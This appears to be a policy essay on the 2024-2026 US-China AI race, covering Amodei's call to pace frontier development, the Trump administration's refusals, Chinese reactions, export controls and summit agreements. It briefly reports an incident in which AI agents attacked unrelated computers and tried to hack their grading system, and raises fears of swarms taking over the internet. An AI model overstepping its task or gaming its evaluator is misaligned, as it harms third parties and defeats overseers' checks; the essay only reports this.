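In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. Its members had firmer grounds for worry than Frisch and Peierls, since Chinese companies were openly building large models, but they published little evidence that the Chinese state was running its own AGI programme. In the same month Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats this modest accord as a starting point for wider cooperation on AI.

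The next administration preferred the commission's approach. Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight and told his agencies to plan for lasting American dominance (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed it, though it committed them to little.

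The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. Its introduction described the AI race as "America's to win", and the plan mainly proposed cutting regulation, building data centres faster and selling American AI to allies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

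These officials made the stronger form of the claim, that the race is itself a reason to build. None of them argued that American AI adds no risk. A government that accepts the stronger form has little reason to ask how much danger its own programme adds.

### Amodei's plan

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over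 the whole internet.

He proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

- Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
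- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and verifiable.

Amodei wants companies to pace development by taking enough time to make each model safe, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have. This pacing does not mean a halt to training. He thinks a pause would have made little sense when campaigners first asked for one in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He writes that doing safety research on those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

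Today's models are worth studying, and Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He also believes that companies could gain this time without giving up the American lead, but doing both would be difficult. China lags by about seven months on average, so American companies could delay reaching any given level by up to that long and still get there first. To delay by a year or two and still be first, they would need China to slow down too, or their lead to grow.

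Amodei's plan is to slow China down partly by agreement and partly without it. He wants talks, but he also wants Washington to stop sales to China of the best chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Anthropic had already estimated that such measures, together with an end to distillation, might produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is about the delay Amodei hopes for.

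Garekar reports that Amodei's main rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed his call, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Altman told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over the dangers, went further than Amodei in hoping that Chinese developers, faced with the same problems, would reach the same conclusion, and that a mutual slowdown would then be easy.

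### The administration's answers

Trump answered the next day in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he also thought winning would help deal with the risks. This is again the stronger form of the claim, which holds only if an American win would displace the Chinese programme.

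A day later Trump instead called the warnings a hoax during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, and wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. If the danger is a hoax, American AI adds no risk regardless of what China does, so the argument about a rival is unnecessary. Trump has used both arguments, sometimes together. On 26 September he told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", because the people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

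Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, took the danger more seriously. He wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but he didn't want the country to lose its edge over China. Two days later he said that a moratorium would give up that edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that AI companies should answer for what they build, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports both remarks. Johnson was rejecting a moratorium that Amodei hadn't asked for. A year earlier, Pethokoukis had likewise rejected a demand that the superintelligence statement didn't make.

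David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's chief AI adviser, wrote that the companies set the pace, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. This is a fair challenge to people who race while asking others to stop them. But Sacks expects companies to show restraint that the administration thinks would be foolish for a country, even though each company faces the same difficulty with its competitors that the government says it faces with China. If one American developer stops, its competitors are only weeks or months behind. An agreement among all of them might break competition law, which is why Amodei asked for government support.

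Trump's remark that the United States is "leading China by a lot" also weakens his case. A larger lead gives American companies more time to work on safety without falling behind, much as York argued about the hydrogen bomb. Officials could reply that the lead is large only because nobody slowed down. That may be true, but the lead does nothing for safety if no one can ever use it to slow down.

A few months earlier, in June 2026, the administration had made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for more than two weeks because it feared that users could get around their safeguards against hacking. Garekar notes that officials had to use export control law because there was no AI safety law. The withdrawal affected the use of existing models, not research on new ones, but it showed that the government was willing to hold back the country's leading developer over a danger it believed in,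 despite competition with China.

Trump met the heads of the big AI companies at the White House on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

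### The case for refusing

Amodei accepts much of the best argument for refusing to slow down. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called China "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and the country most likely to overtake it, and described it as an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote. An official who shares this fear may prefer a somewhat higher chance of an accident in an American data centre to a world in which the Communist Party has the strongest AI, with no court or election to check its use. The arithmetic of delay does not address this fear, which concerns a different danger from loss of control.

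It is also hard to check that a rival is keeping its promise. The Soviet Union hid a huge germ weapons programme for two decades, and much AI research happens on computers that look the same whatever runs on them. If AI now speeds up AI research, a rival gains more from a few months of cheating than it used to. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. He calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pacing. In September 2026 his own company had only just promised to admit them, and there was no tested way to check an American laboratory, let alone a Chinese one.

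*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the first part of this case, arguing against Amodei that authoritarian rule at home does not make a state a threat abroad. The two are different, but the post relies on how China has behaved without decisive superiority over other countries, while those who want to race worry about how it would behave if it gained that superiority. Amodei also puts AI companies, including his own, next after authoritarian governments on his list of dangers, because they control the data centres and could influence hundreds of millions of users.

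The argument is strongest against an American slowdown long enough for China to take the lead. It is weaker against one short enough that the United States would stay ahead, and very weak against a conditional commitment, which would end if China broke its word. The Senate said what it would not accept when it objected to the Kyoto treaty in 1997, but Trump and Johnson have not named any terms on which they would agree to slow down.

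### Who stands to gain

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money or votes at stake. Anthropic sells models that compete with cheap Chinese ones, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out when Amodei asked for tighter chip controls. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", which means getting rules written that burden smaller or newer competitors more than one's own company. Sacks added that AI companies had selfish reasons to slow down, because they would face enormous legal claims if their products made a highly damaging cyberattack possible. Huang, who dismisses the risks as overblown, sells the chips used in the race. Trump believes light regulation is driving economic growth, and congressional elections were less than seven weeks away when he was asked to change course.

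These interests are a reason to examine the arguments more closely, and they weaken some more than others. Anthropic gains from a ban on selling chips to China, so its support for one is weak evidence that a ban is wise. It gains much less from outside inspections and incident reporting. Sacks's remark about legal claims also supports the companies' warning to some extent, since a company that fears being sued for a catastrophe presumably thinks one is possible. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. He meant this as a sign of a hoax, but people who ask for rules against their own interest are usually more believable.

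### What China is doing

Chinese official plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% penetration of AI devices and agents across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A 2017 national plan did aim to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. But a government that mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals needs only models close to the frontier, and Chinese companies have been getting those by following American companies.

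The companies' ambitions go further than those set out in the plans. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong survey of Chinese statements, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that the developer Zhipu AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AI that matches people but not in AI that goes far beyond them, though Eddie Wu's roadmap to superintelligence at Alibaba does not quite fit that. Either way, these companies are working on the same technique that worried Amodei in September, and an official who says that China would get there eventually can point to them.

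The Chinese Communist Party's view may be shifting. On 16 November 2026 its theory journal, Qiushi, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's view and not as a change of policy. Greater alarm in Beijing could make a mutual halt more or less likely. In the game models, a government that sees more danger is more willing to join one, but a government that has just understood how powerful the technology might be could also decide to race for it.

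Chinese officials have rejected an American-led slowdown as firmly as Trump has. The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said fear-mongering would hinder sound global governance. The Global Times, a Party-run newspaper, published the views of several experts who saw the slowdown as containment. They argued that both the companies that wanted to slow down and the politicians who refused aimed to keep China behind. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would actually slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

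This is partly fair. Amodei does want to restrict China's chips and cooperate with China at the same time, and the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang criticised him for that. Calling the danger just a cover story is unfair, since the Party's own journal described much the same danger two months later. The Global Times shows only what the Party wants readers to think. But Ma's prediction is close to the replaceability claim from Beijing's point of view, with the Americans as the rival that will build AI regardless. Chinese officials can quote Trump in support of it.

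Private talks have not been much more encouraging. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall describes meeting Party advisers and laboratory directors in Beijing around the time of the presidents' May 2026 summit. When he remarked that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Sakharov said that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trap, and the reply suggests a similar suspicion.

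### Did American policy change Chinese behaviour?

The best evidence concerns chips. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that the Biden administration's export controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive to make its own technology. Chinese industrial plans had set targets for domestic chips since at least 2015, so the controls seem to have sped up work already under way, as American bomb tests did in the Soviet Union.

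The effect has outlasted the controls. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than those allowed before. Writers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, objected that this "directly contradicts" the administration's stated aim of technological pre-eminence (CNAS (2025)). They also thought it naive to expect China to stay "hooked" on American technology, and they were right about that. The ban ended in January 2026, but months later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, testified that Nvidia had completed no sales and that Chinese policy was an obstacle, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times.

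A government racing to build superintelligence would probably have bought those chips at once. Beijing instead seems to have prioritized its own chip industry over faster AI progress in the next year or two. This is consistent with China competing, but its leaders may be planning for a longer contest than American officials describe. Chinese companies had different priorities, and some were training models on restricted chips abroad. The case is also evidence against the idea that an American concession will bring a friendly response, although selling chips with a 25% export tax was more a business deal than an act of restraint.

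Any effect of race talk alone is harder to find. Stan notes that the commerce ministry responded to Amodei's essay as if the American government had written it, so people in Beijing who want to press ahead can clearly use American rhetoric to make their case. Soviet officers used American threats, real and invented, in a similar way. But no published record shows Chinese leaders approving a programme or a budget because of something an American said, and the race talk came at the same time as the chip controls, which hurt Chinese companies far more. Mateusz's worry that an American project might provoke a Chinese one is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it happened.

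### What the two governments agreed

Neither Trump nor Xi proposed a limit on AI when Xi visited Washington in late September 2026. On the morning of their talks, 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). In public, Xi instead said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

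Trump and Xi did agree on two small things: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The channel was largely Bessent's work. Some people compared it to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would call for using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House announced that both countries would now call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Beijing said only that it "respects" his choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

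Kratsios then wrote that the dialogue could not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme of control". He had taken the same position at the United Nations a year before. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Washington had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

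The presidents met again at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no written statement released after the talks that mentioned the military agreement.

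| Subject | What officials announced | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Regular exchanges on risks and benefits | Any limit on what either country builds |
| Incident channel (September) | Both countries will set one up | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump: the two countries will do some jointly | What the guardrails are |
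| Military decisions (November) | Bessent: humans will stay involved | A written record |

These steps resemble the opening stage of the draft treaty, in which the two governments would exchange information before accepting any limits. An incident channel could be valuable if a swarm of AI agents escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, but it would not require either country to build less. The military agreement, if it holds, is broader than the one made in Lima in 2024, but it has a weaker basis, because it rests on one side's spoken summary.

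### Second place

A deal on pacing would also have to offer China something. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States has to be ready to threaten to hold back Chinese AI in order to get a mutual deal.

Their premise fits what Chinese officials and experts said in September, and it points to a weakness in Amodei's plan. If both countries slow down equally while the export controls stay in place, the United States keeps its lead for good. In the earlier game, a joint halt was worth 0.6 to each state, and each would keep to it once the danger of building alone passed about 13%. If a halt in second place is worth only 0.3 to the follower, the follower will keep to it only once the danger reaches about 23%.

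Washington could use throttling as a bargaining counter only if it were prepared to give it up. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place during the talks, and Trump has lifted some of them in return for money instead of restraint. On 19 November, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, a rule took effect requiring licences for American chips in data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. Officials could have used the meeting to bargain over the rule, but there is no sign that they did.

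### Leading and accelerating

In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes American legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules on pacing. He still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

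The essay also discusses how the replaceability claim applies to a company. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders expected to make the total risk from AI lower than it would have been without them. They hoped that other companies would copy their safety practices, and did not plan to displace unsafe AI by building safe AI first. In the terms of the worked example, this is the case in which A's presence lowers the risk of B's programme by more than A adds. As evidence, Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and those companies soon became much more interested in that practice.

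Amodei then admits to a "real tension". A company in the lead has more influence on the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Followers' imitation of o1 suggested the same effect, and Amodei is describing his own company. If this is true of Anthropic, it is true of the United States. The weaker form of the claim then holds only if the lost time would have been useless, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two would be very useful.

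The benefit he describes is much less likely to carry over from companies to states. American AI companies hire from the same pool of people and sell to the same customers, so a good practice at one puts pressure on the rest to adopt it. Chinese developers lose few recruits to Anthropic. They read American papers closely and could benefit from the safety methods published there, but access to a method doesn't by itself create pressure to use it. So far, American companies have more reliably sped up Chinese AI development than pressured Chinese developers to adopt good practices.

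### Has anyone answered restraint?

The clearest instance of competitors matching a company's safety step is inside the United States. Anthropic promised on 12 September to admit evaluators, and 17 days later six companies signed the White House accord, which Amodei says called for similar steps across the industry. The accord came quickly, but it is voluntary, and the president, who had gathered the companies, might have wanted something similar anyway. It also concerns inspection, and no company has yet slowed down and seen a competitor do the same.

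Trump went from leaving AI "exactly where it is" in September to announcing "joint guardrails" in November, four days after the Qiushi article appeared. Xi's call for human control might have influenced the change, but Trump did not say so. Without knowing what the guardrails are, it is impossible to tell whether either government gave anything up.

American officials are probably right that China would not slow down alone. It has refused to, and its companies want to build self-improving AI. But the officials' argument also assumes that China would not slow down even if the United States did, and nothing that happened in 2026 tested that. The United States first restricted chip exports to China and talked of winning, then offered to sell it chips, and later offered a hotline. Neither government has offered to build more slowly if the other does.
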